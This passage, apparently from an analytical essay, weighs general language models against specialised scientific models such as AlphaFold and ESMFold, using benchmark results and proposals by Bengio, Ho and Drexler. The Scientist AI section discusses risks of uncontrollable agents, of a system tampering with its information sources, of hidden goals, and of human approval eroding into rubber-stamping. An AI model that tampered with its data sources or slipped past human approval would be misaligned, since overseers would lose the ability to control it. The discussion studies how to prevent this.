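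Specialised work continues, however. Some of the former team went to projects on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and others to Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug discovery. Isomorphic has 17 candidate molecules in development and its own successor to AlphaFold 3, according to *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (2026), an Economist article in Hindustan Times. Kohli describes the changes at Google DeepMind as an expansion of its science. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), explains the break-up less dramatically, saying that AlphaFold had largely done the job it was built for and that researchers elsewhere were already carrying the work forward.

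The reorganisation is weak evidence about what science needs. Google is competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to sell agents, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, moved first to a team improving Google's coding models and then to Anthropic. A company may reorganise because programming tools sell well, regardless of its views on biology.

Google's new Science Skills package lets an AI agent use more than 30 databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database of predicted protein structures and AlphaGenome, a specialised model of DNA (Quartz, 2026). Here the general system makes the specialised ones easier to use but doesn't replace them.

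### One model for every task

In the Hindustan Times article, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, makes the stronger claim that a developer who wants a model for one task should build one that can do every task. He cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that AI systems for tasks such as chess and speech recognition improved once researchers stopped telling them how to do the job. If Chen is right, a general model should eventually beat specialised ones even at the tasks they were designed for.

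Sutton's lesson doesn't support a conclusion as strong as Chen's. Sutton warns against building human knowledge into a model, which is a separate matter from how many tasks the model does. GraphCast contains no equations for the movement of air, so it fits the lesson well, yet it only forecasts the weather. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) uses Sutton's lesson to reach almost the opposite conclusion to Chen's. He expects new treatments to come from pattern recognition on huge sets of new biological measurements, with robots running experiments day and night, rather than from a human-like understanding of science. If he is right, clean data may become much less scarce than Schmidt and Mahesh expect. But he also expects chatbots to come up with some of the studies, so he isn't relying only on narrow tools.

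A general model that gains from learning many tasks together would be better evidence for Chen's view. The same article reports preliminary work, led by Yong Liu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which found that training a version of Alibaba's Qwen language model on protein-folding questions improved its reasoning in other areas. This suggests that scientific training can improve a general model, but it doesn't show that the model predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold does. According to R&D World, OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Rosalind specifically for biology and medicine, so even the company that pursues one model for everything sees some value in specialising.

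### What the argument supports

Without Chen's stronger claim, the shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many valuable scientific problems are open-ended, so nobody can specify in advance what form the answer will take. (Empirical.)
2. Many of them also lack the large, consistent datasets or accurate simulators that a specialised model needs. (Empirical.)
3. Choosing the question, selecting methods and interpreting conflicting results take broad knowledge. (Empirical.)
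4. Specialised models therefore cover only part of research, and something with broad knowledge has to do the rest. (Follows from the first three.)

The "something" could be a human scientist, as it always has been. Science needs general AI only if there are too few scientists or they work too slowly. Noahpinion argues for this premise in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026). Expanding the research workforce eventually means hiring less able people, and the newsletter cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this has lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53 per cent. Companies can add AI researchers by building more data centres. This is a good reason to want general systems, but it mostly supports the claim that they would bring results sooner, not that some results would never come without them.

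The argument also supports generality much better than it supports autonomy. A language model could read the papers, compare the simulation with the binding test and recommend the next experiment, then wait for a biologist to approve it. That would provide the breadth that Schmidt and Mahesh want, though the work would go more slowly. Amodei's plan needs far more autonomy, since nobody could approve every step that millions of copies take.

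The argument also doesn't establish a need for human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. The powerful AI that Amodei describes could write extremely good novels, but finding a drug target doesn't require that ability. A system with broad knowledge of biology, chemistry and statistics might be enough for most of the scientific work in question.

A system could also weigh evidence differently from people and still be right, although Schmidt and Mahesh say that agents model the human process of discovery. Human writing still matters because it records most of what people know about experimental methods and how they fail. Developers who want a model with broad scientific knowledge have no obvious substitute for it.

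### Interests and evidence

Nearly everyone who makes this case stands to gain if people believe it. Amodei's company sells general models, and Kohli, Hassabis and Manyika work for Google or its parent. Schmidt once ran Google and co-founded Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation where Mahesh leads work on AI for science. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits.

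AI companies also have a reason to do science because they are running short of hard problems for training and testing their models. Open questions in mathematics are useful for this because a computer can check a formal proof. Kohli told The Economist that science and mathematics are a "playground" of challenges that drives innovation in AI. A company could therefore benefit from using general models for science even if specialised ones would serve scientists better.

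These interests are a reason to check the factual claims, but they don't make the reasoning wrong. Any biologist can judge whether cells change over time and whether different methods give conflicting answers, and Noahpinion reaches a similar conclusion from outside the AI companies. The companies' claims about their own products are harder to check. Quartz reports Google's claim that Science Skills cut a complex analysis of a rare genetic disease from hours to minutes in internal tests, but someone who doesn't sell the product needs to confirm that figure. The same caution applies to people with an interest in specialised tools, such as van Grieken, whose company sells protein-design software.

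## Proposals between the two

Science may need systems with broad knowledge, but that doesn't mean they must also have goals, imitate people or run experiments unsupervised. Yoshua Bengio wants a general system that has no goals and doesn't imitate people. Shirley Ho wants one model for all the natural sciences that learns mainly from measurements and simulations. Some laboratories already use a third arrangement, in which a language model plans the work and specialised models make the predictions.

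| Proposal | Generality | Imitation of people | Autonomy | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (Bengio) | Wide | Removed, if the design works | None in the basic version | No upper limit |
| Cross-science model (Ho) | Wide within the natural sciences | Little | Low, unless developers add an agent | A talented undergraduate's, in every science |
| Language model with specialised tools | Wide planner, narrow tools | Strong in the planner | Depends on how many steps people approve | Moderate planner, very capable tools |

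### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the worst risks come from AI agents that people can't control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world, and argues that a system needs all three to be dangerous in this way. Aguirre says much the same about his own three properties. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and only report probabilities.

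It has two parts. The world model proposes theories, written as statements about causes and effects, and weights each one by how simple it is and how well it explains the data:

P(T | data) ∝ 2<sup>−L</sup> × P(data | T)

Here L is the length of theory T in bits. If two theories explain the data equally well but one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

The inference machine uses the weighted theories to answer questions. The probability of answer Y to question X is

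P(Y | X) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

Suppose that one theory, with a weight of 0.7, gives a 10 per cent chance that a drug damages the liver, and another, with a weight of 0.3, gives an 80 per cent chance. The combined estimate is 0.07 + 0.24, or 31 per cent. A system that used only the theory with the higher weight would report 10 per cent and miss most of the risk.

Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum, partly from examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on as many generated games as it needs. They hope science is similar, so that a modest amount of real data is enough to find the theories. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories within a single field.

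To avoid imitating people, a Scientist AI needs its training text in a different form. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company says its product is safe, the training data record that the company said so on a certain date, without treating the claim as fact. The network then has to explain why the company said it, and one explanation it must consider is that the claim is true. An ordinary language model learns to reproduce the answer of the one writer in ten who names Sydney as Australia's capital, whereas a Scientist AI should conclude that the writer was mistaken.

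Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design further. An "Explainer" suggests statements that might bear on a question, and a "Predictor" judges how probable they are. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, so it has no direct incentive to steer them. The paper's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

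P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof groups all possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, since serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them. This argument is plausible, but the guarantee depends on it. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse.

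### Is choosing an experiment a kind of acting?

A Scientist AI could also suggest experiments. It would look for those expected to reduce its uncertainty about the theories the most:

gain = H(T) − E[H(T | result)]

H is the uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over possible results. With two equally likely theories, H is 1 bit. An experiment provides no information if both theories predict the same result, and 1 bit if the result is certain to rule one of them out.

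The 2025 paper describes how to train a network to find good experiments. The system picks a possible experiment and a theory, then simulates the result as if the theory were true. One network learns from many such simulations to estimate the gain, and a second learns to propose experiments more often when their estimated gain is higher. People then carry out the experiments they choose and add the results to the data.

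One objection is that choosing experiments is already a kind of acting. If biologists usually follow the system's suggestions, the system largely determines which cells they infect and which patients they sample. The experiment generator also prefers some experiments to others, and the 2025 paper defines having a goal as preferring one outcome in the world to another. A search for information could also have bad results, since getting into private medical records, for instance, might reveal more than any permitted trial.

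Bengio and colleagues recognise that the system might try to tamper with its sources of information. They would rule out experiments that do this and have another copy of the Scientist AI check each proposal for harm. The generator would also learn only from simulated results, so it would get no reward for persuading anyone to run an experiment. This answers the worry about hidden goals well. The generator still has a goal, but it is explicit and limited, and people can refuse its suggestions. Their ability to refuse would protect them less if they came to approve every suggestion without reading it.

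A related criticism is that people could easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent. They could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio says he now plans to build an agent in roughly this way. The same network would also estimate the chance of harm, and the developers would train it not to choose actions where that estimate is unreliable. If this works, the agent would be more honest than today's agents, but the proposal would no longer avoid autonomy.

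### How far the work has got

Bengio's non-profit organisation, LawZero, is developing the Scientist AI. When he recorded the interview in April 2026, even a rough version that could assign probabilities to statements was still a plan. In July, Nvidia donated computing resources to train and test the main components, according to LawZero (2026). The 2026 theory paper sets out what rewriting the training text must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method for doing it.

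*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts to make AI safe by design differ significantly from how leading models are usually trained. Bengio says his approach needs only a new training objective and differently prepared data. He expects the agent version to need about as much computing as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford by itself. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that critics think it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio's answer is to start with something simpler, a language model adapted to check what other AI systems propose to do. That would be useful sooner, but it would still have learned by imitating people.

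The Scientist AI would itself be a general model, so its success wouldn't show that science can do without such models. But Bengio and colleagues think specialised networks may be enough for much of science for now, because most research stays within one field. Where a problem needs more breadth, they suggest using a general Scientist AI to train a specialised one. Scientists would then need the general model to build their specialised tools, but might not need it afterwards.

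### One model across the sciences

Ho, an astrophysicist, leads Polymathic AI, a non-profit collaboration of more than 40 scientists. In *Building an AI Polymath* (2026), she argues that language models encode what scientists have written but lack a grounded understanding of the physical world, while models such as AlphaFold are each confined to one field. She wants a single foundation model that learns from telescopes, medical scanners, sensors and simulations, and can apply what it learns in one field to another.

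The main technical difficulty is that every instrument produces data in its own format. Ho's solution assumes that data comes in only a few basic shapes, such as time series, images, three-dimensional grids and networks of connected points. Developers would write one method for each shape that converts the data into tokens. The brightness of a star and the pressure in a pipe are both time series, so the same method would convert both. A language model would convert a description of the instrument and its settings into further tokens, which the network would use to interpret the numbers. The design uses some human language, but mostly to label the measurements.

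Polymathic AI has built parts of this. Its AION-1 model was trained on data from more than 200 million stars, galaxies and other objects, observed in 39 different ways, and can sharpen low-resolution images. It is broad for an astronomy model but covers only that science. Walrus, which the group released in 2025, covers more fields. It was trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, including plasmas, sound waves and exploding stars, and predicts how such a system will change over time. These systems all involve fluids or other continuous materials, so Walrus is also far from a model of all the sciences.

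Ho's plan depends on whether training in one field helps in another. To test this, researchers can train one model on field A and then on field B, train another on B alone with the same total computation, and compare their errors on B. Ho reports, without giving figures, that in small and some medium-sized tests in fluid dynamics, training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics.

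In an earlier study by members of her group, *Multiple Physics Pretraining* (2023), a network trained on several kinds of fluid simulation adapted to unfamiliar systems better than one trained from scratch, and better than networks first trained on ordinary videos. The second comparison suggests that the physics in the training data helped, and not only the practice at predicting moving images. But water, air and the gas in a galaxy obey closely related equations, so these results provide good evidence for transfer between neighbouring fields and very little evidence about whether training on genomes could help a model understand stars. Ho says that nobody has a rigorous measure of how much knowledge a model carries from one discipline to another.

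In *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery*, the computer scientist Carla Gomes (2026) points out that many fields have little data but a great deal of established theory, which is a strong reason to doubt that more data will be enough. She calls the belief that enough data can fully replace knowledge "misguided". Her group built the laws of X-ray diffraction and thermodynamics into a neural network that identifies the crystals in a mixture from its X-ray pattern, in which the signals of different crystals overlap. The network found the structure of a family of bismuth, copper and vanadium oxides that human experts had been unable to work out, and this led to a better material for making fuel from sunlight.

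Ho would reply that transfer should help most in fields with little data, because a model can learn from a related field that has plenty. This works only if a suitable related field exists. She also thinks that large models may learn physical laws from data without having them built in, though she considers the right balance an open question. Gomes shows that sciences can also share knowledge without one model having to learn them all. By changing the rules and the data, her group adapted the same design from crystals to mapping where 500 species of North American bird live.

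### A language model that directs specialised ones

Laboratories can get both breadth and accurate predictions without waiting for a new kind of model. The Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, combined a general language model with existing protein tools. The researchers wanted nanobodies, small proteins derived from antibodies, that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. Older nanobodies often bind poorly to these variants because the virus's spike protein has changed.

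The work went roughly as follows.

1. People set the problem. They also defined two roles for the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o: a principal investigator to lead the project and a critic to look for mistakes.
2. The language model, acting as principal investigator, chose the rest of its team: an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. All were the same model with different instructions.
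3. In a series of written meetings, the language model decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from nothing. It chose three tools, ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta, and wrote code to use them.
4. The protein tools did the predictions. ESM, a protein language model, scored possible mutations by how plausible the changed sequence looked. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for several proteins at once, predicted how each mutant would fit against the spike protein. Rosetta, an older program based largely on physics, estimated how strongly the two would bind.
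5. The language model's code combined these scores to pick the best mutants, and repeated the process to add further mutations. This gave 92 designs.
6. People made the 92 nanobodies in a laboratory and measured what they bound to. Two bound better to one of the recent variants, JN.1 or KP.3, and still bound strongly to the original virus.

GPT-4o could not have predicted those structures itself, and AlphaFold-Multimer had no way to choose known nanobodies as a starting point. But a computational biologist could have made the same decisions, and the study did not compare GPT-4o with a human team using the same tools, so it shows that a language model can do this planning, not that it does it better or faster than people. The result is also preliminary, because a nanobody that binds to the virus may still fail to stop an infection.

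GPT-4o, the planner, came out in 2024 and is well short of human-level ability. If it was good enough to direct these tools, at least some projects that need a general model don't need a human-level one. Harder projects might, partly because the planner has to detect when a tool is unreliable. AlphaFold-Multimer, for example, was known to be weak at predicting how antibodies fit their targets.

### Drexler's services

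In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, made an older argument for dividing up the work. He thought people were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single agent with its own long-term aims. Companies build AI to perform particular services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, each with a limited task, budget and amount of time. One of these services could be developing new ones. A large enough collection could then take on any task, including unfamiliar ones, although no single system in it would be a general agent.

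Drexler expected generality to come from a whole collection of services, whereas a single language model now provides much of it. But a general model can still do limited jobs. In the Virtual Lab, each meeting had an agenda and an end, and the model produced a decision or some code for people to use. This is close to what Drexler meant by a service, even though one model performed many such services.

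The strongest objection is that a planner that keeps sending tasks to services and acting on the results is itself an agent, however limited each task is. Gwern's economic argument also applies, because a company can save time by removing the people who approve each step.

Drexler argues that large projects don't need one system in charge of everything. Some services can propose competing plans and others can criticise them, while people choose a plan and decide how much to spend. This makes oversight possible, but it doesn't ensure that people will take the time to do it. How much oversight delays a project depends on the work. Making and testing 92 proteins takes long enough that a day spent checking the designs hardly delays the project. In research that runs entirely on computers, the same check could take longer than the experiment, so there would be much more pressure to drop it.

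## Specialised and general models on the same scientific task

In the Virtual Lab, GPT-4o left the structure prediction to AlphaFold-Multimer. It would not have needed to if language models could do the specialists' work themselves, and several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026. People often mix up their results with those of two other kinds of test, so it helps to separate three comparisons:

- A specialised model against a general language model on the specialist's own task, such as predicting a protein's structure.
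- A science-tuned language model against a general one, usually on written questions. Both are language models.
- A large scientific foundation model against a much simpler statistical method. Neither is a general language model.

### Language models on the specialists' tasks

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, ran the most direct test on proteins. They gave four leading general models the sequences of 180 proteins, none longer than 300 amino acids, and asked for the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. The models had to write the coordinates as text, without tools. The measure of success was the TM-score:

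TM = (1/L) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1 / (1 + (d<sub>i</sub>/d<sub>0</sub>)²)

L is the number of amino acids, and d<sub>i</sub> is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i after software has laid one structure over the other. The scale d<sub>0</sub> grows with the length of the protein and is about 4.6 ångström for 150 amino acids. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that places every atom a distance d<sub>0</sub> from its true position scores 0.5. As a lower baseline, Liu and colleagues also scored random walks, chains that turn in random directions.

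| System | FoldBench proteins | CASP16 contest proteins | Structures published in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.197 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold (specialised) | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

The general models did barely better than chance. They nearly always produced a readable file (707 times out of 720), so they could follow the request but could not predict the protein's shape. The specialist models' high scores in the last column are partly due to easy proteins, since copying the most similar known structure scores 0.844 on the full set those proteins came from. The full CASP16 set is the better test because copying scores only 0.469 on it.

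Liu and colleagues have some evidence against the objection that writing out hundreds of coordinates is an unnatural task, and that a language model may contain more information about a protein than it can put into text. They connected a small structure-predicting network directly to the internal calculations of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, so that Qwen didn't have to write anything. The network scored 0.347 with a Qwen that had no protein training and 0.346 with only the letters of the sequence, so Qwen added almost nothing. However, Qwen is probably much smaller than the leading models in the table, which might contain more information about proteins.

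The group's own system, Calpha, gives Qwen the missing knowledge. It feeds Qwen information from ESM2, a protein language model, trains it on protein tasks, and passes the result to SimpleFold, an existing structure predictor. Calpha scored 0.808 on all 334 FoldBench proteins. Connecting ESM2 directly to SimpleFold, without Qwen, scored higher, at 0.822, and the difference was larger for long proteins. Liu and colleagues also trained the two versions differently, so Qwen may not account for the whole gap. A general model can gain a specialist's ability this way, but here it got much of that ability from specialised parts and did not improve on them.

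All this applies to language models working without other tools. A language model that can run ESMFold will return ESMFold's structures, with the same accuracy. A biologist who asks such a chatbot for a protein structure may therefore get a very good one, but the specialised model will have predicted it.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no language-model agent that matches specialised weather models at numerical forecasting. One obstacle is the size of the output. GraphCast, a specialised model, describes the atmosphere at a single moment with about 236 million values, and a language model writing 100 values a second would need about 27 days to write them.

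Researchers therefore mostly test language models on other kinds of weather work. *Zephyrus* (2025) describes agents that write code to analyse weather data. These agents scored 27.8 to 44.2 per cent higher on weather questions than the same models using text alone, but they all failed completely at global forecasts three months ahead.

Some tests of this kind don't measure forecasting skill, though they appear to. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), an agent writes discussions of the weather over the coming days, but its forecasting tool returns what actually happened, taken from the ERA5 reanalysis. A good discussion therefore shows only that the agent can describe weather. The survey recommends testing such agents with the numerical forecast held fixed, to see whether they make warnings clearer or faster.

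The third task is predicting how a molecule will behave in the body, for example whether it will reach the brain or disturb the heart's rhythm. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (Guo and Ding, 2026) compared four types of method on 26 such properties, using about 165,000 measurements. It split the data into training and test sets in three ways and scored each result on two metrics, which gave 156 comparisons. Methods trained on the measurements came first in 153 of these, and language models came first in the other three.

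That result doesn't reflect how a chemist would use a language model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote rules linking parts of a molecule to its properties, and a program then applied them. Neither model was given the test molecules or could train a predictor on the data, although an agent could do so with a short program. *MolE-RAG* (2026) reports a test more favourable to language models, in which software looked up relevant chemical information and added it to the question. With this help, they closed most of the gap to specialised neural networks on numerical properties and on three of six classification tasks, but not on toxicity. Language models may therefore do worse on these tasks partly because they lack information, which is easier to fix than an inability to use it.

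### Science-tuned language models against general ones

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 language models on 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions come with images such as spectra and microscope pictures, and the researchers removed or revised any that a model could answer from the text alone. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent and the four science-tuned models averaged 25.0 per cent. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 per cent, and 56.1 per cent with web search.

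Herron, Yin and Wang (2025), in *SciTrust 2.0*, found a similar result with older models. They compared four science-tuned models with three general ones: OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. On open-ended chemistry questions, the general models scored between 0.64 and 0.95 out of 1, and the science-tuned ones between 0.30 and 0.49. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped write these questions and marked the answers, which might have favoured o4-mini but would not explain why Claude and Llama also outscored the science-tuned models.

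Neither test compares general models with models like AlphaFold. Both tests pose questions in words, which AlphaFold can't read, and their science-tuned entrants are also language models. Even *LiveProteinBench* (2025), which is entirely about proteins, draws its "domain-specific" entrants from language models adapted to biology. These results therefore aren't evidence that general models have overtaken specialised ones, if "specialised" includes models like AlphaFold.

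The results may not be strong evidence about scientific training either, because the two groups of models also differ in size and age. All four science-tuned models in Science Edge Evaluation belong to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern family. Two versions of the same release, labelled as having 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, scored 22.0 and 29.0 per cent. The older Intern-S1 Pro scored 16.3 per cent, while the newer Intern-S2 scored 32.8 and beat eight of the general models. General models improve just as quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 25.6 per cent and its successor, K3, scored 38.7, a 13.1-point increase that exceeds the gap between the two groups. Han and colleagues accept that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of scale and training. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, including 500 by Claude Opus 5.5, which lowered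 the average for general models.

Model size can't fully explain the performance gap in SciTrust 2.0. Meta's science-tuned Galactica has 120 billion parameters, slightly more than Llama 4 Scout's 109 billion, but did much worse. Galactica dates from 2022 and Scout from 2025, and in between developers learned a lot about training and began using far more data. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, roughly 150 times the 257 billion tokens of scientific text used to train FORGE-L, another science-tuned model. Age and the amount of training could account for most of the gap, though these tests can't show how much.

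A fairer test would compare one model before and after scientific training. Liu's group did this twice with Qwen3.5-9B, with opposite results. For Calpha, the group retrained the whole model, mostly on protein tasks, and its accuracy on 350 general exam questions fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used much lighter training, on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins. This raised Qwen's average on ten reasoning tests from 45.1 to 48.3 per cent, with small gains on chemistry and laboratory questions. Training on the shapes of random sets of points raised the average by only 0.9 percentage points, so real proteins seem to have mattered. But Google's Gemma model gained almost nothing from a version of the same training, and Qwen remained poor at folding proteins.

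This is mixed evidence for Mark Chen's argument for building one model for every task. Skills can carry over between tasks, but training a model for one task can also make it worse at another.

Training a language model for a single narrow task can still be worthwhile. *WeatherSyn* (2026) presents a model trained to write weather reports from forecast maps. About 60 per cent of the details in the model's reports were correct, compared with 49 to 53 per cent for three general models. The general models were small or a year old, and the test questions came from the same collection as WeatherSyn's training data, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

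### Large scientific models against simple methods

The remaining comparison tests whether a large scientific model is any better than the low-compute methods scientists already had. It does not include general language models.

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They also want to know what happens when they alter two genes together, but the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes in a human cell form about 200 million pairs. Several groups have trained foundation models on data from millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting such results. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders published a test of five of these models and two other neural networks in Nature Methods, titled *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

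For pairs of genes, their simple baseline added up the separate effects:

predicted change (A and B) = change (A) + change (B)

If switching on gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale, and switching on gene B raises it by 0.5, the formula predicts that switching on both will raise it by 1.5. It can't predict any interaction between A and B, which is what biologists most want to know. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested them on the other half. Every model had a larger error than the formula. For single genes whose alteration was not in the training data, no model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a guess that every gene has the average effect.

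A cautious prediction can have a low average error and still miss the few large effects that would interest a biologist. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested how well the models found interactions, and the models did poorly there too. The simple linear model improved most with data from other experiments in which people had altered genes. Data from millions of undisturbed cells helped much less, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

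In *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, Orvieto (2026) finds a similar pattern in models of DNA. He cites Ziqi Tang and colleagues, who tested whether the internal representations of pretrained DNA models help predict how cells regulate their genes, and found no substantial advantage over machine-learning methods from the previous decade. The study may underrate the large models, which could do better with further training for each task. Orvieto, who designs neural networks for long DNA sequences at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks the field has copied too much from methods used for text and should build models around the structure of DNA. He admits that his own designs have so far brought only minor improvements on biological benchmarks.

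Most of the models compared in Guo and Ding's study of drug molecules were not general language models. The oldest, classical methods won the most comparisons, 74 of 156. These include random forests, which combine the votes of a few hundred decision trees. Models pretrained on large collections of molecules written as text won 45, and neural networks that treat a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds won 34. The classical methods were strongest when the test molecules resembled the training ones, and the neural networks often did about as well when the molecules were less alike. Many of the winning margins were small. The main scoring used each neural network's best test result from any point in its training, so the classical methods' lead may be larger than it looks.

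AlphaFold proved itself in a blind contest, and these studies don't cast doubt on that. They suggest that it succeeded because it had the right data and a design suited to them, and that a large network trained on a lot of biology won't necessarily do as well. That is a reason for caution about plans such as Shirley Ho's single model for all the natural sciences. The results also strengthen the case for specialised tools. If a random forest is often the best predictor of how a drug will behave, some useful scientific AI needs far too little computing to reach any of the proposed limits on training.

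### Mathematics, where the order changed

The best AI systems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, were specialised. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

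A year later a version of Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. An experimental reasoning model from OpenAI got the same score. By May 2026 another general OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a research problem.

The specialised and general systems overlapped. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry both contained language models, and Google gave its 2025 Gemini, a general model, extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. The problems also change every year, so the four solved in 2024 and the five solved in 2025 are not directly comparable. Specialised systems had not fallen behind in 2025. The start-up Harmonic reported that Aristotle, its system built for mathematics, which also uses Lean, solved five of the same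 six problems.

People no longer need a purpose-built system to get mathematical proofs, but they still need one to predict protein structures or the weather.

### Text, measurements and checkable answers

A natural explanation is that general models do better where the knowledge is in text and a computer or an expert can check the answers, while specialised models do better where the knowledge is in measurements. This fits most of the results above. Mathematicians write down nearly everything they know, and their proofs can be checked. No text describes how the atoms of a new protein are arranged or how the air over the Atlantic will move next week, so models that predict these things have to learn from measurements.

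Answers can also be checked in fields where specialised models lead. A laboratory can check a predicted structure, and anyone can check a forecast by waiting. Checkable answers help both specialised and general models, because developers can use them as a training signal. They seem necessary for the rapid progress of language models in mathematics, but they can't explain why specialised models still lead elsewhere.

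Chess fits this explanation less well. The strongest players are specialised engines such as Stockfish, which examine millions of positions a second. The explanation predicts that general models should win, because the rules fit on a page, people have written thousands of books about the game, and it is always clear who won or whether the game was drawn. A task can favour a specialised system because it needs a huge amount of one kind of calculation, even when all the relevant knowledge is in text. This may partly apply to weather forecasting too, since a forecast contains so many numbers.

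Science Edge Evaluation falls between the two categories. Its questions require models to combine what scientists have written with measurements shown in an image, and even the best general model answered little more than half correctly. Han and colleagues found that the most common error was misreading the image, such as a value on a spectrum, followed by ignoring the image in favour of familiar science. Relying on text therefore sometimes made models less accurate. Ignoring the image accounted for about 40 per cent of errors in three of the four science-tuned models, roughly twice the typical share, possibly because they were trained on so much established science.

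General models can also improve on tasks that depend on measurements. Calpha came close to a specialised model after its developers gave Qwen protein data and specialised parts, and the language models in *MolE-RAG* improved when they had the right chemical information. Each kind of model does well on the kind of data that its developers trained it on or that its users supply, and general models have so far learned mostly from text. Their disadvantage could shrink if developers trained them on enough measurements. However, they would need the same measurements that a specialised model needs, so they don't solve the problem of missing data on these tasks. If a biologist only wants a structure, letting a chatbot run ESMFold is also much cheaper than training the chatbot to replace it.

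## How many scientific problems have enough data for a specialised model

A specialised model has to learn its task from measurements or simulations, and for many tasks nobody has produced enough of either. The share of science that such models can cover depends on how many problems already have suitable data and how quickly people could produce it for the others.

### The conditions for another AlphaFold

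In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) listed three conditions for a problem that suits AI: a vast number of possible answers, a clear objective, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator (a program that calculates what an experiment would show).

Many problems have enough possible answers to suit a specialised model. Hassabis estimates in the lecture that a typical protein could in principle fold in about 10<sup>300</sup> ways. Chemists designing a drug could choose among more than 10<sup>60</sup> small molecules, according to *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay by Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024). The usual difficulty is finding a clear objective or enough data.

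Griffin and colleagues add a fourth condition, a test of progress that the whole field accepts. They favour tests like CASP, the blind protein contest, because entrants can't have trained on the answers. They also advise choosing problems that allow partial success, since developers learn little when every attempt fails completely. They say a problem often suits AI in principle but has to wait until the data exist.

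### What the Protein Data Bank cost

In *AI for science needs reasoning, not just data*, Schmidt and Mahesh say that AlphaFold depended on roughly 170,000 measured structures, which took 53 years and about $21 billion of experimental work to assemble. They expect other fields to need "decades, not years" to meet the same conditions.

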